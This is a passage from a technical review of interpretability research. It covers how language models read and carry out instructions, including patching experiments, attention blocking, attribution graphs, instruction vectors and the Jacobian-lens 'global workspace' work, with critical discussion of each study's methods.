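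The drop makes sense because a patch after layer 10 changes only what attention heads in layer 11 and later read from the keyword. By then, heads in the first ten layers have already copied information from the original keyword to later tokens. Once the patch has no effect, those tokens already contain the keyword information that the output depends on.

Pola and Balasubramanian interpret the onset as the point where the model stops reading the instruction and starts carrying it out. Their experiment supports the claim about reading better than the claim about carrying out, because the model could start carrying out the instruction at later tokens while those tokens still draw on the keyword.

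The same doubt applies to their two-step tasks. In one, the prompt lists "color: indigo" and "animal: camel", and the correct answer is the first letter of the selected field's value, "i" for the colour or "c" for the animal. The onset came at about the same depth as in the one-step tasks. Pola and Balasubramanian conclude that the model has determined what to do by that layer, however complex the task. But the keyword matters only for the first step, so the model needs to read it only once, however many steps follow.

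As a control, they also patched tokens in the list of facts, and the answer never changed. The facts are identical in both prompts and come before the keyword, so their vectors are identical too, and patching them could not have changed the answer.

Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, blocked attention to find the layer after which a model no longer needs to read the task from its prompt. Their prompts contained an instruction to translate between English and French, five examples and a new sentence. From a chosen layer upwards, they prevented the attention heads from drawing on the instruction and the examples. In Llama 7B, which has 32 layers, blocking from about layer 18 hardly affected translation into French, and blocking from about layer 14 hardly affected translation into English. Blocking from much lower layers ruined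 the translations. At layers between these two ranges, starting the block one layer higher could improve the result by more than 20 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation.

When Sia and colleagues also blocked attention to the sentence being translated, Llama did not regain its normal quality at any starting layer they tried. So Llama stopped needing the instruction and examples well before it stopped needing the sentence. The depth at which the instruction and examples were no longer needed varied between models. In GPT-Neo, which also has 32 layers, it was about layer 25. Instruction tuning did not noticeably change this depth in Llama 7B. These results are stronger evidence about examples than about instructions, since two of the four models could hardly translate with only the instruction.

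### First the request, then the retrieval

Once the keyword has stopped mattering, its information must be at later tokens. Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, looked for it at the last token of the prompt. They built 15 datasets in which each prompt combines a context, such as a short story, with a request, such as a question about the city where it takes place. Any request in a dataset makes sense with any context in that dataset, so they could pair them freely.

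Suppose the first prompt tells a story set in Valencia and asks for the city, while the second tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the main character's name. Variengien and Winsor saved the residual vector at the last token of the first prompt and patched it into a run on the second. In Pythia-2.8b, a model with 32 layers, the result depended on the layer:

| Layer of the patch | Answer | What the answer combines |
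|---|---|---|
| Before 13 | "Bob" | Second request, second story |
| 15 to 16 | "Paris" | First request, second story |
| After 27 | "Valencia" | First request, first story |

In the middle row, "Paris" is not the right answer to either prompt, so the patch cannot have copied a finished answer. At that depth, the last token's vector encodes the request but not yet its answer. The later layers then retrieve the answer from the story in the current prompt. With patches at these layers, the model answered the transplanted request as accurately as it normally answers the request in its own prompt.

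Variengien and Winsor tested 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, each only on tasks it could already do. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, the transplanted request raised the probability of the mixed answer to at least 70 per cent of what the model normally gives to right answers. In Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers, the effect was strongest between layers 39 and 43 for every task. The patch also worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the vector seems to encode the meaning of the request and not just its wording or position.

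The division holds for layers but not for individual components. In Pythia-2.8b, some heads helped retrieve the city only if it had a particular name, such as "Cusco". Different heads in the same layers retrieved other cities.

One test also suggests that the later layers rely on this vector. Variengien and Winsor added distracting text to the stories, which reduced Pythia-12b's accuracy to 15.5 per cent. When they patched in the last token's vector from one clean prompt with the same question, accuracy rose to 97.5 per cent, even though the later layers could still draw on the distracting text in the prompt.

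In Pythia-2.8b, the request appears suddenly at the last token, between layers 14 and 15. Variengien and Winsor doubt that a single layer turns a question into a usable request. They suspect that much of the processing happens earlier, at the question's tokens, and that attention then moves the result to the last token. This would fit the keyword experiments, in which the keyword also loses its influence abruptly.

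Pola and Balasubramanian also patched the last token of the context in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The patch had almost no effect before the onset and some effect after it, which agrees with this account. But its flip rate never reached that of the keyword patches. This is hard to explain because a patch in the final layers at the position that produces the answer should copy the other prompt's answer, as it did for Variengien and Winsor. Perhaps the model produced its answer from a later position, for example because a chat template added more tokens.

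Studies of prompts that contain examples describe similar stages. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), heads in the early layers attend to the query, heads in layers in the teens attend to the arrows in the examples, and heads in layers 20 to 29 attend to the labels that match the query. According to *From Compression to Expression* (2025), the layers first condense information about the task from the examples and then expand it.

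### Processing the text and producing the answer

Variengien and Winsor patched only the last token, so their results do not show whether an instruction also changes how the model encodes the text it applies to. Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, studied this in models from the Llama 3.1, OLMo-2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered "yes" or "no" in five tasks: whether a text is grammatical, whether it contains a stereotype, whether its reasoning is consistent, whether it fits common knowledge, and whether its last sentence follows from the story before it.

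Each prompt put the instruction before the text to be judged, put it after the text, or replaced it with four solved examples. At every layer, Waldis and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the correct judgment from the average vector over the judged text, and separately from the average vector over the output tokens. They treat the judged text as where the model processes language and the output as where it produces language.

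Across the three prompt forms, the probes' accuracy varied by at most 0.7 percentage points in either direction at the judged text and by up to 2.2 points at the output. The rank correlation between the probes' accuracy and the models' own accuracy, which can run from −1 to 1, was −0.15 for the judged text and 0.62 for the output. Waldis and colleagues conclude that instructions mainly affect how a model expresses what it has encoded.

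The second correlation may partly result from how it was measured. If the output vectors include the one for the "yes" or "no" the model has just written, a probe can read the model's answer from it, and the probe's accuracy will rise and fall with the model's. Consistent with this, the output probe agreed with the model's answers most often in the early layers, where a token's vector is still close to its embedding.

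To test cause and effect, Waldis and colleagues put the instruction first and blocked attention heads from attending to it. Blocking access only at the judged text lowered the models' accuracy by 4.0 points. Blocking it at all tokens after the instruction lowered accuracy by 58.0 points, although probe scores fell by only 0.8 points at the judged text and 3.0 at the output.

The larger drop overstates the effect on the judgment itself. Accuracy was about 66 per cent before the intervention, so a loss of 58 points leaves about 8 per cent, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Many answers must have been neither "yes" nor "no", because the instruction also specified the answer format. Waldis and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat the drop as an upper bound on the effect.

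The smaller drop is better evidence, because the output tokens could still use the instruction, including its request for "yes" or "no". The models did nearly as well when nothing from the instruction could reach the judged text. However, the effect depended on the task, and accuracy on grammar fell by 13 points.

The probe results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title. The probes detect the right judgment, not the instruction, and they do not test whether the model will comply with an instruction as it writes a reply. Whatever the user asks, a model may encode that a sentence is ungrammatical. The probe would then be equally accurate for every prompt form, even if the instruction changed the sentence's vectors in many other ways. In the antonym prompt, for example, attention could add information about antonyms to the vector at "small" without changing how easily a probe can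 detect that the word describes size.

### Text that comes before its instruction

When the instruction comes after the text, it cannot change the text's vectors at all, because heads never draw on later tokens. The vector at position $t$ in any layer is a function of the tokens up to $t$:

$$h_{\ell,t} = F_\ell(x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

The prompts "small. State its antonym." and "small. State its comparative form." produce identical vectors at "small" in every layer. Likewise, if the user asks a question only at the end of a long document, the model encodes the whole document without any information about the question. The instruction can then affect processing only at its own tokens and later ones, where attention heads select from what the document's vectors already contain.

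The model can still combine the instruction with the earlier material. *Instruction Anchor* (2026) finds that, in models that process both images and text, the tokens of an instruction near the end of the prompt gather the relevant information from the earlier material. The answer tokens do not seem to rely mainly on direct attention to that material. In "small. State its antonym.", the vector at the last full stop can therefore depend on "small" and might already encode "big".

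Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, show that the order of a question and a list can affect the method a model uses to answer. They asked Llama-70B to pick an item from a list, such as the only fruit. When the question came after the list, a small set of middle-layer heads at the end of the prompt attended to the matching item. The heads' queries encoded what to look for, and the keys at the list items encoded what each item was. When the researchers copied the queries from a prompt about fruit into one about vehicles, the model picked the fruit in the new list 86 per cent of the time. Preventing these 79 heads from taking information from the list cut accuracy from 100 to 22.5 per cent, while doing the same to random heads had almost no effect.

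When the question came before the list, transplanting the queries hardly worked. Sen Sharma and colleagues suspected that the model now checked each item as it read it and stored the result in the item's vectors as a flag. Suppose the list contains a peach, a bus and a violin, and the question is which one is a vehicle. They replaced each item's vectors in all layers with vectors from runs on the same list with other questions. Only one item's vectors, say the violin's, came from a run whose question that item matched. They also replaced the vectors at the last two tokens, at a single layer, with vectors from a run where the question was which item is a fruit.

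If the model matched items against a question at the end of the prompt, it should choose the peach or the bus. Patching the last two tokens in the early or middle layers made it choose the violin, which fit neither question. The same changes had little effect when the question came after the list. So an instruction that comes first can change how the model encodes the text after it, and the model can use that change to answer.

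This contradicts the conclusion of Waldis and colleagues if that conclusion applies to instructions in general, but it doesn't contradict their measurements. A probe for whether a peach is a fruit would probably succeed in either order, because a peach is a fruit whatever the question. But the flag records whether the item matches the current question, and a probe for the item's category could miss that.

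The model may also use flags even though blocking attention from the judged text to the instruction has little effect. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that the heads that match items at the end of the prompt remain partly active when the question comes first, so if one method fails, the other may be able to replace it. Blocking attention can therefore show that a model doesn't need to encode the text in light of the instruction, but the model may still normally do so.

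### Early summaries and just-in-time computation

When the instruction comes before the query, the model could summarise the task before processing the query, or assemble it only when producing an answer. Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue for an early summary, because they could partly replace an instruction with activations from its last token. Li and colleagues argue that the representation that causes a model to perform a task forms "just in time", at the token before the answer.

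Li and colleagues used prompts that contain examples instead of an instruction. Each example has the form "Q: query", followed by "A: answer" on the next line. The formatting tokens (the two letters, the colons and the line break) are the same for every task, so their vectors can contain information about the task only if attention has brought it there. The researchers took the vector at each formatting token and patched it into the same place in a prompt without examples. For most tasks, only vectors from the colon after "A" made the model perform the task, although a probe could identify the task at almost every formatting token.

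The probe remained accurate for nine list tasks that used the same kinds of words, so differences in vocabulary do not fully explain its success. Probes trained on the other formatting tokens also identified the task at the second colon, with no errors for tasks that had a single answer. Information identifying the task therefore persists through the prompt in a fairly consistent form, but at most positions it is not enough to start the task when moved to another prompt.

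In prompts that combine different tasks, the vector for each later task also forms just before its answer. In one such prompt, the model had to give an antonym, the capital of a country and a French translation, in that order and separated by commas. Patching the vector at a comma into the matching comma of a prompt without examples produced the right next answer in 30 to 46 per cent of cases in the Gemma models. Patching the vector from the colon before the first answer into the same comma worked less than 1 per cent of the time. The comma's vector had almost no effect on answers after the next one.

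Li and colleagues also took the vector at the first colon, which comes before the query, and patched it into the second colon of a prompt without examples. This partly restored performance on some tasks, so the models have some usable information about the task before they process the query. That makes the boundary less clear. Patching the vector into the first colon may have failed because later heads did not draw on that position enough.

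The measurements of Li and colleagues and Bigoulaeva and colleagues are compatible because their experiments differ. One used examples and the other written instructions. Li and colleagues patched a single layer at a time, whereas Bigoulaeva and colleagues found the largest effects when they patched two layers together. A single-layer test could miss a summary spread over several layers, which Li and colleagues name as a limitation of their method.

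The two studies also measured success differently. Li and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the right one exactly. Bigoulaeva and colleagues used the reciprocal of the right answer's rank among possible next tokens. If a patch moves the right answer, "big", from tenth place to second, this score rises from 0.1 to 0.5, while exact-match accuracy stays at zero. An early summary could therefore have a clear effect on the rank-based score and none on exact-match accuracy.

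The other experiments do not settle whether the keyword's information goes to the end of the instruction or straight to the last token of the prompt. The keyword's effect disappears by a certain layer, which shows that its information has moved on by then, but not where it went. When Waldis and colleagues blocked access to the whole instruction, they also blocked access to any summary stored at its last token.

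Both accounts could be right about the same prompt. The lower layers could summarise "state its antonym" at the full stop, and heads in the middle layers could copy the summary to the last token, where it determines the answer. One could test this by letting later tokens attend to the instruction's full stop but not to its words. If the model still answered "big", the summary would be enough, and if it didn't, later tokens would need something from the words themselves.

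## How an instruction selects later computation

Once information about the task reaches the last token of the prompt, it has to make the later layers turn "small" into "big" rather than "smaller". It could change which positions the attention heads draw on, open some MLP gates and close others, or supply a vector that later layers combine with the one for "small". To tell these apart, researchers have to follow the computation from one component to the next. Lindsey and colleagues did this for antonyms by tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence 'The opposite of "small" is' in English, French and Chinese.

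### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of a single run of a model on a single prompt. Most of its nodes are features, and the arrows show how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output.

Lindsey and colleagues got the features by training a transcoder, a second network that imitates the output of the model's MLPs. The features are the transcoder's 30 million units, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The imitation is imperfect, so for each prompt they add error nodes equal to the difference between the real and imitated outputs. These nodes have no interpretation, but their size indicates how much the graph leaves unexplained.

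The transcoder doesn't replace the attention heads. Lindsey and colleagues take the attention proportions from the model's real run and treat them as constants. With attention and rescaling fixed, features affect one another linearly, and the strength of an arrow is a product of vectors and matrices. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), which builds graphs of the same kind, gives a formula that simplifies to:

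$$a = \sum_{s} f_s\, J_s\, g$$

Here $f_s$ is the vector that the earlier feature writes at layer $s$, and $g$ is the vector with which the later feature reads. The matrix $J_s$ carries a change through the frozen computation, from where the earlier feature writes to where the later feature reads. Suppose a feature at "small" writes 2 into one dimension of the stream. A head at the final token takes half of its input from "small" and copies that dimension unchanged, and a later feature reads it with a weight of 3. The arrow then has strength 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3.

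The full graph is too large to read, so the researchers remove nodes and arrows that contribute little, label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand. The resulting graph describes the imitation, not the original model, so they treat it as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original. They estimate that the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they present are successes.

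### Operation, operand and language

In all three languages, the computation has separate parts for the operation (antonym), the operand ("small") and the language. Lindsey and colleagues replaced each part with features from another prompt:

| Part | Location of the features | Replacement | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Final token, middle layers | Synonym for antonym | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
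| Operand | "small", early layers | "Hot" for "small" | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | Final token, first few layers | Another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

The features for synonyms and for "hot" came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese, so the model represents the operation and the operand largely independently of language. Of the 27 features in the shared parts of the graphs, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 survived pruning in all three. The most influential features therefore varied more between languages than the simplified diagrams show.

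Of the three tests, swapping the operation is the most similar to replacing "state its antonym" with another instruction. When synonym features replaced the antonym features, the features that promote "large" became less active, while features earlier in the graph didn't change. So at this depth the model has not yet combined the operation with the operand, and later layers can apply a different operation to "small".

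But the swap changed the answer only when it made the synonym features about four times as active as they are on a real synonym prompt, and the reported swap uses six times. Perhaps it had to be this strong because other parts of the prompt still favoured an antonym, since the swap left the keys and values at the word "opposite" unchanged.

The vectors that synonym and antonym features use to read the residual stream all point in broadly similar directions, and the vectors they write are at most slightly opposed. The model therefore doesn't seem to switch between the two operations by reversing the sign of a single direction.

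### Why a head attends where it does

In the most important step of the antonym graph, the antonym features help turn "small" into "large". Lindsey and colleagues found that, in the French version, the features seem to do this by changing where attention heads attend. Their method cannot detect this effect because it takes the attention proportions as given. They call the case a kind of counterexample to their approach.

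In the numerical example above, the head takes half of its input from "small". Without the word "opposite" in the prompt, that share might have been a tenth, and the arrow would have had a strength of 0.6. The graph includes the share of 0.5 but doesn't explain it. An attribution graph therefore shows which paths carried signal in a particular run, but not why those paths were open, which matters more for understanding an instruction. Later work often still holds attention constant, including *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* and *DifFRACT* (2026). *DifFRACT* applies the method to an image generator and calls explaining attention itself a separate, harder problem.

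Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed part of that problem. Before softmax, a head's score for two positions is a product of the vector at the query position, a matrix, and the vector at the key position. If both vectors are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

$$q \cdot k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, u_j \;+\; \text{terms for biases and errors}$$

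The numbers $a_i$ and $b_j$ measure how active each feature is at the query and key positions, $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the features' directions, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Suppose a feature for "opposite" has an activation of 2 at the final token, a feature for adjectives has an activation of 3 at "small", and the matrix gives this pair a weight of 0.5. The pair adds $2 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 3$ to the score. If "small" and one other token had split the head's attention equally, the share going to "small" rises from 50 to 95 per cent.

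Kamath and colleagues also wanted to know which heads carry each arrow. This is hard to compute in transcoder graphs because the number of chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. The researchers instead trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each arrow spans one layer and no chain contains more than one head. With this method, arrows through the MLPs are no longer linear, so some arrows may be valid only for the prompt being studied.

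On the French antonym prompt, a limited set of heads carried the signal from "small" to "large". Inhibiting the "opposite" features on the query side made the French word for "large" much less likely, and the model began to predict "petit" ("small") itself or near-synonyms such as "faible" ("weak"). Inhibiting adjective features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. This is good evidence for selection through attention, because the "opposite" features help determine where the heads attend, and the answer depends on those features.

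Some attention heads may be able to produce the antonym almost alone. *Antonym Heads Predict Semantic Opposites in Language Models* identifies heads, in models of various sizes and architectures, whose value and output matrices map words to their opposites, such as "hot" to "cold". Such a head would only have to attend to "small" to write something like "large". But Kamath and colleagues think that Haiku mixes at least two mechanisms on this prompt, so antonym heads probably don't explain everything.

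Their method explains individual attention scores better than the proportions of attention each token receives, which depend on competition between all the tokens. A head may attend to "small" partly because something lowers the scores of other words, and finding such effects still takes manual inspection. Backup heads also complicate the tests. In an experiment on repeated names, Kamath and colleagues had to alter about 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many.

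Other researchers try to make attention itself easier to interpret. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the space in which attention compares queries with keys into small, interpretable subspaces, such as ones for categories of words. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) instead change the model by training it further with a penalty on every attention link, while requiring it to predict text nearly as well as before.

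In a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo, only 0.44 per cent of the links stayed active, and the prediction error rose slightly, from 2.25 to 2.29. Across the experiments, circuits for single tasks needed as few as a quarter of the heads and a hundredth of the links, which makes it easier to identify the heads responsible for an arrow. However, the altered model may carry out an instruction by a different route from the original.

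### Layers that work together

Attribution graphs and most patching experiments assume that researchers can measure contributions one at a time and add them up. Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue that this fails for instructions. Instruction vectors are their name for the residual vectors that they patch from the instruction's last token into a filler token. They patched single layers and combinations of layers on eight tasks, which included antonyms and comparatives. Two layers together often helped more than the sum of their separate effects:

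$$f(x_i \cup x_j) \ge f(x_i) + f(x_j)$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the instruction vectors at two layers, and $f$ measures how much a patch improves the right answer's rank. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call this property superadditivity. Suppose the right answer, "big", ranks 20th among the possible next tokens, and patching either layer 3 or layer 7 moves it to 10th. Each patch then raises the reciprocal rank by 0.05. If patching both moves "big" to second, the gain is 0.45, compared with 0.1 for the two separate gains added together. When the task was to say whether an animal can fly, layers 3 and 7 were one of the best pairs to patch, but patching either one alone helped much less.

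The scale could explain some of this. Moving from 10th to 2nd place counts eight times as much as moving from 20th to 10th, so two patches whose effects on the logit add up could look superadditive in rank. The researchers report the same pattern for logits, which largely answers this objection, but they acknowledge that a patched vector with a very large magnitude can raise the logits of all words at once.

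The key-value cache may explain the interaction. In a normal run, later tokens can draw on the instruction's last token at every layer. Patching layer 3 alone supplies the right vector at that layer, but the heads at that position in higher layers cannot draw on "antonym", because the word is missing from the prompt. Patching layer 7 alone leaves the filler's keys and values in the layers below. If later tokens need information from both depths, neither patch alone can have much effect. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this situation with a toy circuit that needs two components. Bigoulaeva and colleagues do not test this explanation.

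Superadditivity is compatible with the near-perfect accuracy of linear probes on the same vectors. The probes measure how separable the tasks are in activation space, while superadditivity concerns what the rest of the network does with the vectors from several layers. Information with a simple geometric form can still go into a nonlinear computation. Because of superadditivity, tests of single layers or components can underestimate parts of an instruction that act only in combination.

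### Does the instruction vector select a circuit?

To find out how instruction vectors act, Bigoulaeva and colleagues traced paths from the prompt tokens to the output, with the attention proportions, MLP gates and rescaling steps frozen. There were too many paths to examine them all, so they followed each head only to the token it attended to most, or to the top two tokens in a second version. They kept a path if it placed the right answer among the 100 highest-ranked words, and counted how often each head appeared in the kept paths.

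In general, more of these paths started at the instruction's last token than at any other. The exception was a two-sentence instruction, first to determine whether a given animal can fly and then to answer "yes" or "no". In that case, the first full stop had the most paths. This fits the idea that the model summarises a task at the end of the sentence that states it, even if the instruction continues.

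The heads active on these paths in the first two layers were nearly the same for antonyms, comparatives and the colours of animals, but in later layers they differed between these tasks. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that general-purpose heads first build the instruction vector, which then selects a task-specific circuit. They call instruction vectors "circuit selectors".

The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for superadditivity. The paper gives figures for the overlap between sets of active heads, but they compare the two versions of the tracing method on the same task. They do not compare one task with another. The overlap is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For antonyms and comparatives, in the base and tuned models, it was as follows:

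| Layers | Overlap between following one link and two |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.81 to 0.91 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.18 to 0.27 |
| 14 and 15 | 0.24 to 0.48 |

An overlap of 0.25 means that two lists of ten heads share only four. So in the later layers, which heads count as active depends heavily on how many links the researchers follow. These are the layers where the tasks are supposed to use different circuits, so some of the apparent difference between tasks could reflect an unstable measurement. The researchers compared the tasks by looking at heatmaps.

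The selection of paths could also create differences, because a path counts only if it favours the right answer, which is "big" for one instruction and "smaller" for the other. A head that copies "small" might count for the comparative and not for the antonym, even if it does the same thing in both runs. The similarity of the early layers is unsurprising, because both instructions end in a full stop with the same embedding, and the early layers can have added little that is specific to the task.

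A control for wording is also missing, since two differently worded prompts may use later heads somewhat differently even if the task is the same. The rephrasings that Bigoulaeva and colleagues used for the probes could serve as this control. If the instruction vector selects a circuit for a task, the active heads should differ more between antonym and comparative prompts than between two ways of asking for an antonym.

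The path analysis covered only models with 1 billion parameters and changed nothing inside them. A causal test would patch the antonym instruction vector into a run on the comparative prompt and check whether the later heads switch to the antonym pattern. Removing those heads should then harm antonyms more than comparatives. Until someone runs this test, circuit selection is a plausible reading of the data. The French antonym experiment lends it some support, because changing the features for the operation changed the answer. However, that experiment used a different model, and its prompt was a sentence to complete instead of an instruction.

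### Word-like states in the middle layers

If the operation and the operand are separate, the model needs to store the operand in a format that many operations can use. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such a format in Anthropic's Claude models. They searched for directions in the residual stream that make the model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later, across many different texts.

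They call their method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a matrix of sensitivities: it records how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. For each layer $\ell$, Gurnee and colleagues computed how a small change in the residual vector at position $t$ affects the final-layer vector $h_L$ at the same position and all later positions $t'$. They then averaged the result over positions and a thousand prompts:

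$$J_\ell = \mathrm{mean}_{\,\text{prompts},\ t' \ge t}\ \frac{\partial h_L(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}, \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The second formula turns an activation into a ranking of words. The logit lens does the same without $J_\ell$, so it relies on the middle layer already using the output layer's directions. The J-lens first uses $J_\ell$ to translate the middle layer's directions into those of the output layer. Averaging across contexts keeps directions that promote a word in many contexts and weakens those that promote it in only one.

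The article *J-Space* (2026) applies the J-lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. On the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the J-lens ranked "spiders" first from layer 22 to layer 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

Each token in the vocabulary has one direction per layer, a row of $W_U J_\ell$. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combinations of these directions could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few directions at a time, usually no more than 25, and only with positive weights. They call the set of activations that can be built this way the J-space. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the J-space is not a linear subspace, and that the same dimensions also carry other information.

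The J-space part accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, its contents become readable about a third of the way through the model's layers, and the next token replaces them shortly before the output.

One of the experiments again concerns the opposite of "small". Prompted for it in Chinese, Sonnet 4.5 answered 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger". Replacing them with "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer to 长 ("long"). This shows that the answer passes through a state that an English word can describe. It doesn't show how the prompt selected the antonym operation, because the swap replaced that operation's result.

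### One content, several operations

To exchange two concepts, Gurnee and colleagues read off how much of each word's direction an activation contains and swap the two amounts:

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

The two columns of $V$ are the directions for the two words, $V^{+}$ is the matrix that recovers the amounts $c$, and $\sigma$ swaps those amounts. If an activation contains 3 units of "France" and 0.5 of "China", the new activation contains 0.5 units of "France" and 3 of "China". Everything outside these two directions stays the same.

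They applied the same swap to prompts about France's capital, main language and continent. Sonnet 4.5 answered with China's capital, language and continent. So the prompt determined which operation the model performed, and the swapped vector determined which country it applied to. This is what we would expect if an instruction selects among operations that can all use the same content.

Across 16 operations on countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap's strength was doubled. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was already weak in the J-lens. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that don't match the words for them.

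The weights also seem to favour these directions. In the middle layers, an MLP amplifies J-lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, and some attention heads copy them between positions especially well. When the researchers removed the outputs of the 1 per cent of middle-layer heads that copied them best, the J-space contents changed considerably, but the model's top prediction changed at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent when they removed random heads.

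Swapping "France" changes the operand, while another experiment comes closer to changing the operation. The prompt listed earlier choices between A and B, ending in A, and said that the last outcome had made the model happy or sad. The model then had to repeat its last choice or switch. At the end of the prompt, the J-lens showed words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one, and exchanging these contents reversed the choice between A and B. Both strategies appeared in the prompt, but only the appropriate one was strong in the lens. The model had apparently settled on a strategy before choosing a letter.

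Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reviewed the work at Anthropic's request. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he accepts that the model stores intermediate results in a shared format but stresses that the lens finds variables, not the algorithms that compute them. For example, the lens can show that "France" is present, but not how the word "capital" makes later layers retrieve Paris. Explaining that would require tracing the heads and MLPs that read the "France" direction.

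Nanda also describes a possible exception. In Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with many Chinese tokens, he and two students found tokens meaning "what does this mean" in the J-lens output for puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous sentences. When they steered against these tokens, the model recognised puns and wordplay less often. The tokens could represent an operation the model is about to perform. He calls the result preliminary because steering can also damage the model.

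### Instructions that call up a concept

An instruction can also determine what enters the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the J-lens showed "orange" and sometimes "lemon", though the model wrote neither word. When they told it to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying, the lens showed "nine" and then, in higher layers, "seven".

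Without such an instruction, the target concept almost never appeared. It appeared more often when the model was told to ignore it than when the prompt didn't mention it, but less often than when the model was told to focus on it. Merely mentioning the concept could have nearly as strong an effect as explicitly requesting it. So part of the effect comes from the word's presence in the prompt rather than from instruction-following.

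A second test avoids much of this problem because the question does not name the concept. The researchers put different questions before the same short text. In one example, the next word had to be an adjective. When asked for the next word, Sonnet 4.5 gave an adjective, but no word for "adjective" appeared in the J-lens. When it was asked for the next word's part of speech, such words appeared at three positions in the text. The model used the grammatical information in both cases, but the question determined whether that information was available in word-like form.

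The text was the same in both prompts, so the question must have changed how the model encoded it. This agrees with Sen Sharma and colleagues, who found flags on list items when the question came first. It also helps explain why Waldis and colleagues found that instructions barely changed what probes read from a text, since information can be present under every instruction but encoded in this format only under some.

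The model's count of characters in a line shows the same difference. When continuing a text with fixed line widths, the model broke its lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When asked how long a line was, the model answered 46, and numbers appeared in the J-lens at 20 positions. Replacing the numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65, but the same replacement didn't change the line breaks when the model was only continuing the text.

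### What survives without these states

If instructions worked only by putting concepts into the J-space, removing the J-space's contents should stop the model from following instructions. Gurnee and colleagues tested a version of this by removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position over a band of layers, except those for words the model was already likely to output next.

After the removal, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before on multiple-choice exam questions, judging sentiment, and finding the answer to a question in a given passage. On questions that require an unstated intermediate step, the strongest version of the removal reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Translation, summarising and completing analogies also got much worse. The model solved mathematics problems much better when it could write out its reasoning, probably because the text then held the intermediate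 results.

So the model can still follow some instructions without most of these states, since finding an answer in a passage requires it to respond to the question. It is unclear whether "state its antonym" is one of these instructions. Giving the opposite of a common adjective might be a single well-learned step, but completing analogies, which also depends on a relation between words, was one of the tasks the model did worse on.

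Another experiment shows that a single fact can have both kinds of use. The model read a Spanish passage and was instructed either to continue it or to name a famous author who wrote in its language. Replacing the word-like state for "Spanish" with the one for "French" changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. Across eight passages, the swap changed nearly every answer that required the model to name the language or reason from it, but almost no continuations. The instruction thus determined whether the model's output depended on the word-like state or on some other representation of the language.

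### How reliable the lens is

The J-lens assigns directions only to single tokens, so concepts that need several words are hard to find. It also replaces a long nonlinear computation with an average, so it can miss concepts and produce false positives. Nanda expects these errors to matter more when researchers change activations than when they only read them, because editing with an imprecise direction removes only part of a concept and disturbs others. Dehaene and colleagues note that many of the tokens are redundant, so the limit of 25 directions corresponds to fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read lists of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of them at a time across all the middle layers.

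The J-space directions account for more of the effect than their small share of the variance would suggest. For questions with an unstated intermediate step, Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for the intermediate concept without using the lens, and split each into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. When they also prevented the remainder from changing the J-space in later layers, swapping the remainder succeeded in 6 per cent of cases.

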